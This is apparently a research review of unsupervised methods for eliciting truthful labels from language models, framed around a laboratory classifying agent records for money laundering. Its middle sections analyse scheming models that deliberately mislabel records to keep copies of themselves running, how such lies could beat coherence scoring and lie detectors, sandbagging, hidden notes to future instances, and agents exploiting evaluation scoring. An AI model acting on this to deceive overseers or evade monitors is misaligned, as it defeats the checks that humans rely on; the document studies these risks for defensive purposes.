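When no program can check a piece of text, a second model can judge it. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026), one model writes a response and receives a higher reward when another model, the verifier, assigns higher probability to the response's tokens.

They trained generators of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on everyday requests, with a larger model from Google's Gemma family as the verifier. Two other language models then compared the generators' responses from before and after training. The trained versions won between 52.5% and 71.4% of the comparisons, counting each tie as half a win.

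A further experiment, which trained one small Qwen model with different verifiers, helps to separate the reasons. The trained model won 63.0% of comparisons against the untrained model when its own original version was the verifier, 70.0% with a Gemma verifier, and 55.8% with a verifier whose weights were random. More than half of the improvement over an even split with Gemma was therefore achieved without a different model as the verifier. The best verifier was also much larger than the generator, so some of the remaining advantage may come from a stronger model teaching a weaker one. A laboratory that wants to elicit knowledge from its most capable model would not have that advantage, because it has no stronger model to use.

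The reward also measures how unsurprising a response is, not whether it is right, as Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge. Applied to a verdict, it would turn a slight preference into certainty. Let the verifier assign "lawful" a probability of 0.55, and let p be the chance that the classifier answers "lawful". The expected reward is

p × ln 0.55 + (1 − p) × ln 0.45

Since ln 0.55 is the larger of the two logarithms, the reward is highest when p is 1. The classifier would learn to answer "lawful" every time, even though the verifier assigns that answer a probability of only 55%. This is the same sharpening as before, except that the slight lean toward one answer now comes from the verifier.

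A second model helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's. It would probably catch a classifier that had begun to give meaningless answers, but it would be much less likely to catch an error that both models had learned from the same kinds of text. The same concern applies to combining several probes on one model. Gorbett and Shirazi report no drift towards the verifier's habits but didn't train for long enough to rule it out.

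### From math answers to truth labels

None of these experiments trained a pretrained language model to label claims as true or false. The basic arithmetic still applies, since it was worked out for two answers, and a model would still earn full reward by giving every question the same answer. The collapses that Shrivastava and colleagues saw in fine-tuning suggest that repeated relabeling can also fail on true-or-false tasks, although they used a different training method.

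Majority voting may work less well on true-or-false questions than on math problems, where wrong answers can be spread over many values. If a model is right 30% of the time on a math problem and spreads its errors evenly over seven wrong numbers, the right answer beats each wrong one by 30% to 10%. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so with the same 30% accuracy the right answer would lose the vote by 70% to 30%.

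Votes on a math problem also come from different chains of reasoning, so agreement between them is some evidence that the answer doesn't depend on a single mistake. A classifier that outputs its label as a single token has no such chains, so sampling it a hundred times only estimates a probability that the laboratory could have read directly. Votes would be more informative if the model reasoned about each record before judging it, but its chains of reasoning could all start from the same false belief.

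The choice of training data may make the published results look better than the laboratory's would. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, for experiments that included rewards made without correct answers, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) kept only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. This filtering requires correct answers, and it removes the problems that the model never gets right. The laboratory would have to train on whatever records it had, including those its model consistently gets wrong.

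Labeling the records once and never updating the labels would at least avoid the feedback, and this prevented collapse in Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments. The labels would still contain the model's original mistakes, but those mistakes couldn't lead to new ones. However, this approach may lose most of the benefit of self-training. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, votes from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as votes from the model in training, but training on them produced far less of the improvement that training on correct answers would have given.

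## Models with hidden goals

Fixing the labels before training stops errors from reinforcing themselves, but it doesn't protect against a model that mislabels records on purpose. Such a model represents the right answer but gives a different one because the false label serves some goal. The laboratory would see the same label, "lawful", whether the error was honest or strategic. More knowledge can correct honest errors but not strategic ones, which a more capable model might hide better.

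Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, call a model's statement a lie if the model believes it is false, even without intent to deceive. To find out what a model believes, researchers usually ask the same question in a neutral setting and compare the answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses this approach to separate honesty from accuracy, and reports that larger models are more accurate but not more honest.

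A wrong label on the laundering record could therefore have at least three different causes:

- *Honest error.* The model represents the transfers as ordinary payments to suppliers. (A model that reports what a reviewer would believe also has no aim in doing so.)
- *Reflex.* Training has tied the word "lawful" to split payments, and nothing in the model marks the answer as false.
- *Strategy.* The model represents the transfers as laundering, and labels them lawful because that serves an aim, such as keeping copies of itself in operation.

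### The argument in four premises

1. The model has an aim of its own.
2. It can tell that its labels will shape training.
3. False labels serve the aim.
4. The false labels are coherent.

If all four hold, a coherence score can't penalize the false labels. For ICM the result is worse than that. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 records contain laundering through split payments, and that the model labels the other 980 correctly. On each of the 20, given all the other labels, it assigns "lawful" a probability of 0.95 (an invented figure). With α = 50, and assuming that the other labels stay equally predictable, the two ways of labeling those records contribute

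false labels: 50 × 20 × ln 0.95 = −51  
correct labels: 50 × 20 × ln 0.05 = −2,996

The false labels would score more than 2,900 points higher in the search, and the finished set would be 98% accurate. As with one-sided training sets, the contradiction rule doesn't help.

The score fails here because the suspect model supplies every probability in it. Wen and colleagues say that mutual predictability favors labels that reflect a single concept "according to the model". That concept could be "unlawful, unless one of our own agents split the payments".

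CCS and the PCA probe are less vulnerable to a lying model, because they use its activations instead of its answers. If those activations still represent the truth, a probe might find it.

### Would the model have an aim?

*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) takes its definition of a *scheming* AI from Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. Such a system behaves as its developers intend when it believes they are training or evaluating it, and pursues its own goals when it believes they are not.

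Carlsmith's case for expecting scheming starts with the number of goals that would lead to it. If behaving well in training is a good way to gain power later, a model with almost any long-term goal has a reason to do so. Training rewards good behavior whatever the reason for it. It might produce such a goal by chance and then reinforce it, or it might move the model towards one because that is an easy way to raise the reward. Scheming would be hard to detect with tests, since a schemer would try to pass them.

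He also gives reasons to doubt that models will scheme. Scheming may not help a model achieve its goal, for instance because training could change that goal anyway. A schemer also has to do extra reasoning about how to appear aligned. This could lower its performance, so training may favor models that simply do the task. Developers may be able to deliberately increase this pressure against scheming.

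The burden of extra reasoning seems especially relevant to labeling, because in the methods described above the model usually outputs its verdict as a single token, without writing anything first. It would have to recognize the useful records and choose the false label in one forward pass, so the strategy would already need to be nearly automatic.

The evidence from tests is mixed. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found that more capable models schemed more on average, but results varied greatly between tasks and models. In some of these tests, a model left hidden notes for future instances of itself, which matters if the agents under review are copies of the labeler. *Training Natural Schemers* examines whether ordinary reinforcement learning could produce such behavior in a model that nobody had told about a conflict. The training rewards the model for following a mundane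 policy, such as a business rule favoring certain users, that conflicts with its goal. The paper reports that such training can amplify differences between how a model behaves with and without oversight.

### Base models and the characters they imitate

The main experiments on unsupervised elicitation use base models, and Canavan and colleagues make this part of their problem statement. A base model is arguably less likely to have stable aims than a trained agent, because its developers never rewarded it for achieving a result over a long task. Any apparent aim in its output mostly comes from the prompt, and changes if the prompt changes from a prosecutor's memo to a fraudster's diary.

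But a base model can imitate a deceptive character, and ICM could encourage this by accident. A base model predicts each label partly by inferring what kind of labeler produced the earlier ones. Suppose it starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the labeler is honest. An honest labeler would mark a record of split payments "lawful" 10% of the time, and a corrupt one 90% of the time (all invented figures). The model's prediction of "lawful" for the first such record is then 14%. If three split-payment records in the prompt already carry the label "lawful", perhaps left over from the random start, the odds become

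19 × (1/9)³ = 19/729

The model now puts the probability that the labeler is corrupt at about 97%, and the probability it gives to "lawful" for the next such record rises to 88%. The model has no goal, but its labels would be just as false and predictable as a schemer's.

A character that a base model is imitating should be easier to change than a goal the model was trained to have, since a different prompt or a new random start could lead the model to imitate a different labeler. Using a base model therefore reduces the danger but does not remove it.

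The laboratory might also be unable to keep using a base model. Judging a long record of an agent's actions may require a model that can reason through many steps and use tools. Developers usually produce those skills with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to have aims.

### Would it know what the labels were for?

To label strategically, a model needs some understanding of its situation. An ICM prompt contains many records, each followed by a one-word label, and a model that has read about self-training might recognize the format. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which frontier models showed they were aware of being evaluated and behaved differently. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models have changed their outputs during training to preserve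 a goal.

These results may overstate what would happen during labeling. *Training Natural Schemers* points out that earlier studies of models built to scheme explicitly told the model about its strategic situation. A prompt with only the question of whether an agent broke the law does not include that information.

The labels could be wrong even without the second premise. A model that favored split payments everywhere would mislabel the laundering record even if it had no information about what the label was for. However, it would also mislabel old cases that investigators had already solved, so the laboratory could use those cases to catch it. A model that can distinguish a test from real labeling could label the old cases correctly and still clear the agents in the new ones.

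### What false labels could achieve

The most direct benefit to a model with such an aim is that the agents it clears keep operating. Its labels might also pass the aim to any model trained on them.

In *subliminal learning*, a teacher model passes a trait to a student through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Magistrali and colleagues report that Cloud and colleagues (2025) first found this effect, using number sequences or code as the data. For example, a student trained on lists of numbers from a teacher with a favorite animal would come to prefer the same animal. The effect was stronger when teacher and student had the same architecture.

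A true-or-false label contains far less information than a list of numbers. Magistrali and colleagues tested a channel that is almost as narrow, using two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. A neutral student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A judge had instructions to love cats, lions or pandas, and for each sequence the researchers computed

preference = log P(sequence | animal-loving judge) − log P(sequence | neutral judge)

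They marked the sequence with the highest value as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected, then trained the student on these pairs. The student's preference for the animal generally rose relative to a control, and generally fell when they swapped the labels. A second round sometimes strengthened the effect. The results for pandas were weak, and the shift wasn't consistently largest for the judge's own animal, although one variant of the procedure improved this.

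Subtracting the neutral judge's score isolates the bias, which makes this test easier than ordinary training. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used the judge's full score. The students wrote invented syllables or numbers, and reinforcement learning rewarded the texts to which a biased judge assigned the highest likelihood. Two of the 48 designs failed a validity check. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference moved detectably towards the animal the judge favoured. The effects were small. In one case that Kim and Choi use to illustrate the scale, the likelihood of one animal's name relative to another's differed by about 7% between two runs.

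This kind of transfer is probably a poor model of a deliberate strategy. When Kim and Choi changed "You love" to "You hate" in the judge's instructions, transfer still occurred in three of six designs, compared with five under the original wording. Transfer seems to depend mostly on the animal's name being in the prompt, not on the judge's attitude to the animal. But when the judges preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those dispositions did appear in the students' answers.

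*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the laboratory's case, because the data were numerical labels for an unrelated task. A student with the same starting point as the biased teacher picked up part of the teacher's visual preference. Even with animal names removed, this student's wording was closer to the teacher's than a control student's was on 168 of 334 examples. The control's wording was closer on 71, and the two tied on 95. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) adapts the original test to base models.

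If the laboratory trains its classifier from the same model that wrote the labels, subliminal learning adds little, because the classifier already starts with any aim the labeler has. Subliminal learning matters more if the laboratory becomes suspicious and trains an earlier, clean version on the existing labels. The clean version might partly acquire the labeler's aim, and removing suspicious records might not prevent this. Training a model from another family would probably be safer, since Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different family, but that model would still learn every false label it was given.

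### Would the false labels fit together?

Lies can be hard to keep consistent, so checking for coherence might expose a dishonest labeler. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* supports this with an experiment in which a weak model judged solutions to hard math problems, some of them deceptive. The model detected deception better when it used a measure of how well a solution fit with related ones than when it evaluated the solution directly. Someone writing a deceptive argument has to avoid true statements that would expose it, so the argument can look plausible alone but improbable beside other solutions.

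This result may not carry over to labels. The researchers produced the deceptive solutions by prompting, and they say it is unclear whether the signal would detect deception that arose naturally or through adversarial training. A math solution also has many steps that can conflict with other solutions, which a one-word label such as "lawful" lacks. The judge in that experiment measured the coherence of arguments it hadn't written, whereas in ICM the labeler measures the coherence of its own labels.

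*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) sampled answers repeatedly and found that models fine-tuned to have some trait often took incompatible positions on AI safety and other topics, while frontier models rarely did. The paper concludes that many of these fine-tuned models are broken test cases. A check for contradictions could therefore work well on models fine-tuned to lie and fail on a frontier model that developed a hidden goal in ordinary training.

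### Getting the truth out of a dishonest model

Early results with probes were encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2024), Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers usually still tracked the right answer. But these models were following a simple rule about a name, and their errors served no goal.

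A 2025 study by Marks and colleagues came closer to giving a model a hidden goal. They fine-tuned a model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model developed a general tendency to do whatever a reward model would favor. They also trained it to conceal this tendency, then asked four teams to audit the model without telling them its objective. Three teams found it. The fourth could only query the model, while the others could also examine its weights and training data. When Anthropic reproduced the model with Llama 3.3 70B, the new model did not reveal its objective under automated questioning, and simple methods that used only its outputs failed to uncover it.

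Wang and colleagues included the original version of this model among five settings in which models give dishonest answers. In another setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 followed instructions written in a simple cipher but denied knowing about them. An overseer who can't read the cipher is in much the same position as a reviewer who can't recognize laundering. The team allowed only general training data, with no labels from the test settings, so their methods are relevant to unsupervised elicitation.

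The most effective method was to fine-tune the models on examples in which an assistant admits to deceptive instructions or earlier lies. This raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and also prompting the models to be honest raised it to 65%. The model with the hidden goal was the hardest case, with an honesty rate of 36% after this fine-tuning and 10% with prompting alone. Wang and colleagues aren't sure how much the model knows about its own goal, so they don't know the highest honesty rate it could reach.

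The team then asked the models to judge whether their own statements were false. Without extra training, the average AUROC was 0.82, and the best honesty training raised it to 0.88. Training a model to lie about something evidently didn't train it to keep up the lie in every context. The team takes this as some evidence that coherent deception "may not easily arise by default", but they hadn't tried hard to build a model that lied coherently. They also tried linear probes in two settings, including the hidden-goal model, and dropped them after poor results.

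In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) question whether most such models lie at all. They surveyed seven families of these models and, for most families, found limited evidence that the models believed anything other than what they said. They then built 13 models that reason in writing about a hidden behavior and deny it in their answers. The table shows the median *balanced accuracy* of four lie detectors on these 13 models. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on truthful answers, so guessing gives 0.5. The three detectors that don't read the written reasoning had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on models that lied because a prompt led them to.

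| Detector | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|
| A probe on activations, from earlier work | 0.52 |
| A probe on activations after the question "did you lie?" | 0.65 |
| Log-probabilities of answers to unrelated questions | 0.50 |
| A model that reads the written reasoning | 0.82 |

The last result partly follows from the team's method, because they had used the written reasoning to confirm that the models were lying. The clearest warning is that the second probe worked well when a prompt produced the behavior but much worse when training had produced a similar one. A hidden goal would come from training, so CCS and the PCA probe may have the same problem even though they ignore the model's answers.

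A model's confession is also unreliable evidence that it has a hidden goal. Anthropic built its replica on the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.3 70B. When Cooney and colleagues asked that chat model yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives, on 17 to 27% of the questions it falsely confessed to hidden goals, concealment training or gaming evaluations.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried to train better detectors on known lies, using about 200,000 examples from 12 settings. For their Gemma models, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. The detectors seem to have learned the surface features of each setting. Simply asking a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, gave an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. However, another model checked the data and changed about a quarter of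 the labels, so even the golden labels for lying are uncertain.

Developers can also make models underperform during elicitation. The most effective countermeasure Taylor and colleagues found was fine-tuning on correct demonstrations of the task, and a single demonstration was enough for the models they built. But the laboratory can't do this for its hard records, because the demonstrations would require the correct labels it lacks.

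### The missing experiment

Canavan and colleagues leave scheming models out of their study, and no later publication appears to report unsupervised elicitation on a model with a planted hidden goal. Mallen and colleagues came closest by trying unsupervised probes on their quirky models.

An experiment could use records of fictional agents, with correct labels that the researchers withhold from the elicitation methods. The researchers would train one model to favor a made-up company and conceal this, which could lead it to label agents as lawful when they broke the law for that company. They would train a second model on false documents that describe the company's conduct as legal, and a third to answer "lawful" whenever the company's name appears. An unmodified model would serve as a control. All four would then label the same records using prompting, bootstrapping and ICM, and the researchers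 would train CCS and PCA probes on the models' activations.

Half the prompts would say that the labels will train a monitor, and half that nobody will use them. If the planting worked, the models should differ as follows on records that involve the company:

| Model | Usual label | Truth in the activations | Effect of saying that nobody will use the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Wrong | Probably absent | None |
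| Reflex | Wrong | Possibly present | None |
| Concealed aim | Wrong | Present | More labels become correct |

The researchers would report accuracy on those records separately, because overall accuracy could be 98% even if every one of those labels were wrong. They would also compute ICM's score for the model's labels and for the correct ones. If the false labels scored higher, as in the example with 20 laundering records, that would directly confirm the fourth premise. They could also train a clean copy of the model and a model from another family on the false labels, and test whether either began to favor the company in unrelated tasks.

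*How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that results from models with planted traits depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe, so the experiment would need several recipes. The researchers should also discard any model that contradicts itself when they repeat a question, and check each model's beliefs with tasks that require the hidden knowledge but don't ask about it, as Cooney and colleagues recommend.

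That last check limits the experiment to models whose lies are detectable in some setting, because researchers must detect the belief a model conceals before they can establish that it is lying. Cooney and colleagues point out that this biases the evaluation towards easier cases.

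## Two proposed remedies: ensembles and easy labelled examples

In many of the failures described so far, the model had some basis for the right answer, but the method returned something else. Canavan and colleagues tested two possible remedies that don't need labels for the hard task. *Ensembling* replaces one classifier with a weighted sum of many. *Combination* adds labels from an easier task to an unsupervised method.

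Ensembling might help because truth may be the second or tenth most salient feature when it isn't the first. On COPA, for example, the direction that predicted the right answer ranked second. A method that collects many features is therefore more likely to include truth than one that keeps only the strongest. But the ensemble must also give truth more weight than the other features. Without labels, it can only use agreement among its members, which favors whatever feature most of them share.

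Unlabeled hard examples reveal which concepts the model applies to the hard task, but not which of them is truth. Easy labels identify truth on the easy task, but a classifier trained only on them may not work on the hard one. The laboratory could therefore combine the two, using the hard examples to find candidate concepts and the easy labels to rule out the false ones. This works only if the false candidates give wrong answers on the easy examples.

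### Three ways to combine probes

For the ensembles, Canavan and colleagues took 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or the first principal components. They weighted the probes in two ways. *Consensus weighting* uses no labels:

1. Label the training set with one probe.
2. Compare its labels with those of the ensemble so far. If they agree on more than half the examples, add the probe with a weight of +1. Otherwise add it with a weight of −1.
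3. Repeat until every probe is in the ensemble.

The negative weight reverses a probe that mostly disagrees with the others, so that probes tracking the same feature in opposite directions don't cancel out.

The second scheme measures each probe's AUROC on a labeled easy set and turns the results into weights:

weight of probe k = exp((AUROCₖ − 0.5) / 0.1) / (the sum of the same expression over all probes)

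The constant 0.1, called the temperature, controls how much more weight the best probes get. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of a probe at chance, which has an AUROC of 0.5. But if one probe out of 256 scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.5, the good probe gets only 18% of the total weight. The formula also gives almost no weight to a probe with an AUROC of 0.1, although reversing its predictions would raise its AUROC to 0.9.

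The third method trains a single probe on both kinds of data:

loss = CCS loss on the hard examples + λ × supervised loss on the easy examples

The supervised loss is high when the probe assigns a low probability to a correct label, and λ sets how much the easy labels count.

### Three opinions against two truths

Suppose each math item states whether the user believes a claim, and the user is right half the time. Three probes follow the user's beliefs and two follow the truth. Each probe outputs +1 for "true" and −1 for "false".

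| The claim is | The user believes it is | Three opinion probes | Two truth probes | Sum if all weights are +1 | Sum if the truth probes get −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +3 | +2 | +5 | +1 |
| True | False | −3 | +2 | −1 | −5 |
| False | True | +3 | −2 | +1 | +5 |
| False | False | −3 | −2 | −5 | −1 |

If the four kinds of claim are equally common, a truth probe agrees with the opinion probes on exactly half of them. A weight of +1 requires agreement on more than half, so the truth probe gets −1. A slightly different sample would give it +1. Either way, the sign of the sum matches the user's belief in every row, so the ensemble is right 50% of the time. Adding the truth probes first wouldn't help, because the three opinion probes would still get the same sign and outweigh the two truth probes.

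Suppose the laboratory weights the probes by their AUROC on easy number comparisons, in which nobody states an opinion. Users are right about which of two numbers is larger, so a probe that tracks what the user believes does as well as one that tracks truth. If all five probes have an AUROC of 0.98, each gets a fifth of the weight, and the opinion probes outvote the others again. The joint loss has the same problem because its supervised term can't separate the two features. Which one the probe learns then depends on the CCS term, which tends to favor the more salient feature.

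Researchers could use easy labelled examples to reject a cruder probe that only detected a stated opinion, because its AUROC would be about 0.5 on prompts that contained no opinion.

The labels become far more useful if the laboratory adds random user opinions to the number comparisons. The opinion probes would then fall to about 0.5. If the two truth probes stayed at 0.98, each would get about 120 times the weight of an opinion probe, and together they would have 99% of the total weight.

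### What consensus has to work with

Real sets of probes have a further problem, because a random probe's answers depend most on the directions in which the activations vary most. When consensus weighting flips random probes to agree with one another, their sum should therefore tend towards those directions, which the PCA probe already finds.

Principal components have a different problem because their scores on the training set are, by construction, uncorrelated with each other. A new component will therefore usually agree with the ensemble on about half the examples, like the truth probes above, and chance variation in the sample may determine its sign.

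This may explain why rescaling the probes made performance worse on math problems with a professor's opinion. Canavan and colleagues rescaled every probe so that its scores had the same variance, to keep a few high-variance probes from dominating the ensemble. If the signs of many components are close to arbitrary, rescaling would amplify many weak components that point the wrong way. The team doesn't offer this explanation, but one could test it by repeating the procedure on random halves of the training set and counting how many signs change.

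### Results on the three challenges

| Test | Result for ensembles and combinations |
|---|---|
| Math with a professor's opinion | Accuracy fell, as it did for every other method |
| LIAR, prompt about factual correctness | PCA ensembles avoided political leaning; random-probe ensembles and the joint loss did not |
| Civil Comments, prompt about sexual explicitness | All matched toxicity about as well or better |
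| Shell commands, 99% or 100% safe in training | AUROC of 0.75 at most |
| Math mixed with politics | Relative confidence below 60% |

The LIAR result is the best evidence for ensembling, but Canavan and colleagues say ensembles improve results occasionally but not reliably. On LIAR, they name PCA ensembles in general as the exception, including those not weighted with easy labels, so the benefit may come from using many directions rather than from the labels. Avoiding political leaning also does not show that a classifier has found the facts, because random guessing would avoid it too.

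It isn't clear why the same ensembles didn't help on Civil Comments. Political leaning may be concentrated in a few components, which the others can outvote, while toxicity may be spread across many. Measuring how well each component predicts each feature would test this explanation.

On the shell commands, combining the two kinds of data seems to have hurt performance. The larger model's easy-to-hard probe had reached 0.87 without using the commands, and the joint loss approaches that probe's loss as λ grows. A large enough λ should therefore have brought the score close to 0.87, but the laboratory could not discover this without correct labels for the commands.

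The mixture of math and politics shows a different limit, because number comparisons provide no information about how to score an unanswerable question.

### Number comparisons as the easy set

The hard tasks differ from number comparisons in several ways that could each break the transfer:

- The hard tasks ask about other concepts. "This comment is sexually explicit" can be true or false, but recognizing explicit language has little in common with comparing numbers.
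- The easy statements contain no professor, political party or insult, so a probe loses nothing on them by following such features elsewhere.
- Every comparison has an answer.
- The comparisons are a few words long, whereas a record of an agent's actions may run to many pages. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes struggle with long contexts and conversations of several turns, both of which earlier work had found difficult for language models themselves.

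The joint loss is especially vulnerable to these differences because a linear probe has thousands of weights, so it could use one direction to compare numbers and another to follow the professor. If number comparisons hardly vary along the second direction, and math solutions hardly vary along the first, the probe can do well on both terms of the loss without using the same concept for both tasks.

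Canavan and colleagues also tried adding more datasets from the collection that contained the number comparisons. Preliminary tests on the math problems with added distractions gave similar results. This suggests that a greater variety of simple true and false statements isn't enough, though it is weak evidence about easy examples that contain the distractions.

### How far easy labels reach

Earlier studies reported better results with easy labels. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared models trained on easy science, trivia and math questions with models trained on hard ones, and tested both on hard questions. It measured the share of the possible improvement that easy data recovered, as Shrivastava and colleagues later did for unsupervised methods. Easy data usually recovered 70–100%, including when the only training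 was ten examples in a prompt.

The benefit shrank as the training examples became easier relative to the test questions. On college science questions, examples from eighth-grade tests recovered 74% of the gap, and examples from third-grade tests still recovered 57%. Label quality could matter more than difficulty. On one benchmark, easy training data with 10% of the labels wrong did at least as well as hard data with 20% wrong. A laboratory whose reviewers often misjudge subtle records might therefore do better by labeling only the obvious ones.

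Hase and colleagues tested whether easy examples only teach the model the format, since random labels in a prompt can also recover much of the gap. They used trivial questions in the same format and found that performance still depended on the difficulty of the examples. Their explanation is that easy examples encourage the model to answer truthfully, and that its representation of truth is much the same for easy and hard questions. The combination relies on this assumption, but they tested it on easy and hard questions of much the same kind. They also needed correct answers to the hard questions, so they caution that their results may not extend to questions that people can't reliably label.

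Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that models trained to judge solutions generalized better to harder problems than models trained to write them. They trained evaluators on competition math problems from the three easiest of five difficulty levels, then had them choose among solutions to problems from all five. With 1,024 sampled solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% accuracy this way. The finding is encouraging for the laboratory, since its classifier is an evaluator. But a math evaluator can check a solution one step at a time, and the steps of a hard solution may look much like those of an easy one. Checking the laundering record one transfer at a time would miss the laundering, because each small transfer looks lawful and only the pattern is illegal.

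Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dispute the earlier optimism. They measured difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks, with a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model two units above it has an 88% chance. Kordi and colleagues divided each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups close in difficulty to the training group. When the difference in difficulty was large enough, training could make a model worse than it was before.

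Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of "easy". Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as grade level, barely correlate with difficulty for models. They argue that many questions people call easy are hard for models, so earlier studies may have overestimated the transfer. This is partly good news for the laboratory, because an easy set chosen by reviewers might cover a wide range of difficulty for the model, but it still wouldn't cover records that reviewers misjudge.

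The findings may also differ because Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-trained models, whereas the main results of Hase and colleagues come from a base model. An instruction-trained model already uses more of what it knows, so there is less left for easy examples to elicit. The negative results are therefore stronger evidence about teaching new skills than about elicitation.

### A few labels from the hard task

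If the laboratory could label even a small share of the hard records, those labels might fix specific problems. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulated an unsupervised statistical model of repeated judgments by a language model, then added correct labels for 10% of the items. The labels didn't improve the ranking when the judgments pointed in the right direction, but they raised the AUROC from 0.27 to 0.72 when the judgments pointed in the wrong direction. Reversing the original ranking would have given 0.73, so the labels did little for the ranking beyond identifying which end meant "true".

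The labels also corrected estimates of how common the positive class was. When the language model's judgments only weakly separated the two classes, the unsupervised estimate was 21 percentage points too high, while the estimate with labels was approximately unbiased. The corrected estimate would help the laboratory choose a cutoff even if its ranking stayed the same. Easy labels could replace the labels used here only if the direction that means "true" on the easy task also means "true" on the hard one.

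### Labels from a weaker model

Canavan and colleagues point out that weak-to-strong methods use confidence losses similar to the unsupervised objectives above. The strong model learns partly from the weak labels and partly from a reward for being confident in its own answers.

The usual measure of success is *performance gap recovered*, which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it reaches its full ability. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 0.23 with a 4-billion-parameter model and a much smaller teacher. AI agents based on Claude then worked for five more days and reached 0.97.

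That result shows that near-complete recovery is possible on at least one task. But the agents could submit their methods to an evaluation server and see the scores, which the laboratory couldn't do on its hard records. Anthropic reports that the agents sometimes exploited the scoring in unexpected ways, and it calls for measures that agents can improve without overfitting. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production.

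Weak labels can also make a strong model worse than its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) trained weak image classifiers on one kind of data and used them to label images with added corruptions. For 11 of 19 corruptions, the strong model trained on those labels was less accurate than the weak one. These results are for images, but the laboratory would face a similar shift if it trained a small classifier on obvious crimes and used it to label subtle ones.

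### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* replaces agreement with a different test. It rewards an answer for helping someone else to predict another participant's answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several participants answer a question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The participant whose answer the expert saw receives

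score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, its score is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. The full score sums this over all the other participants and experts. This score measures how much a response helps the expert predict other responses, unlike the cross-model reward described earlier, which measures the probability a verifier assigns to a response.

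The method relies on a theorem from game theory. If all participants and experts have the same expectations about how the answers are related, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to report dishonestly. No other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. A second theorem gives an approximate version of this result for large, diverse groups whose expectations may differ.

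Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the accuracy it had lost, even though the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well. In a separate test, models used as direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times.

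An informed minority can do better here than under consensus weighting, because a participant who understands a problem may also know which mistakes others will make. Suppose most participants would call the laundering record lawful, and the expert initially gives that answer a probability of 0.6. With these invented figures, three possible answers from a source would score as follows:

| Source's answer | Expert's new probability for "lawful" | Score |
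|---|---|---|
| "Lawful" | 0.90 | +0.41 |
| "Unlawful" | 0.20 | −1.10 |
| "Unlawful, but most reviewers overlook payments split this way" | 0.95 | +0.46 |

The correct one-word label gets the lowest score, while the correct answer with an explanation gets the highest. Peer prediction may therefore work better for written answers, which Qiu and colleagues used for training, than for the single-token labels used in ICM or bootstrapping.

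The theorem also concerns honesty rather than accuracy. If all the participants believe that split payments are lawful, they are honest when they say so, even if they are wrong. The theorem covers only deception by one participant at a time. Copies of one model with the same hidden goal could all give the same false answer, and Qiu and colleagues say that such collusion needs further research.

### What the easy examples would need

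The combination works only if the model judges the easy and hard examples by the same feature. Obvious crimes in full-length records are more likely to meet this condition than number comparisons. The easy set should also include some questions labelled as having no answer, because otherwise nothing in it discourages confident scores on unsettled law.

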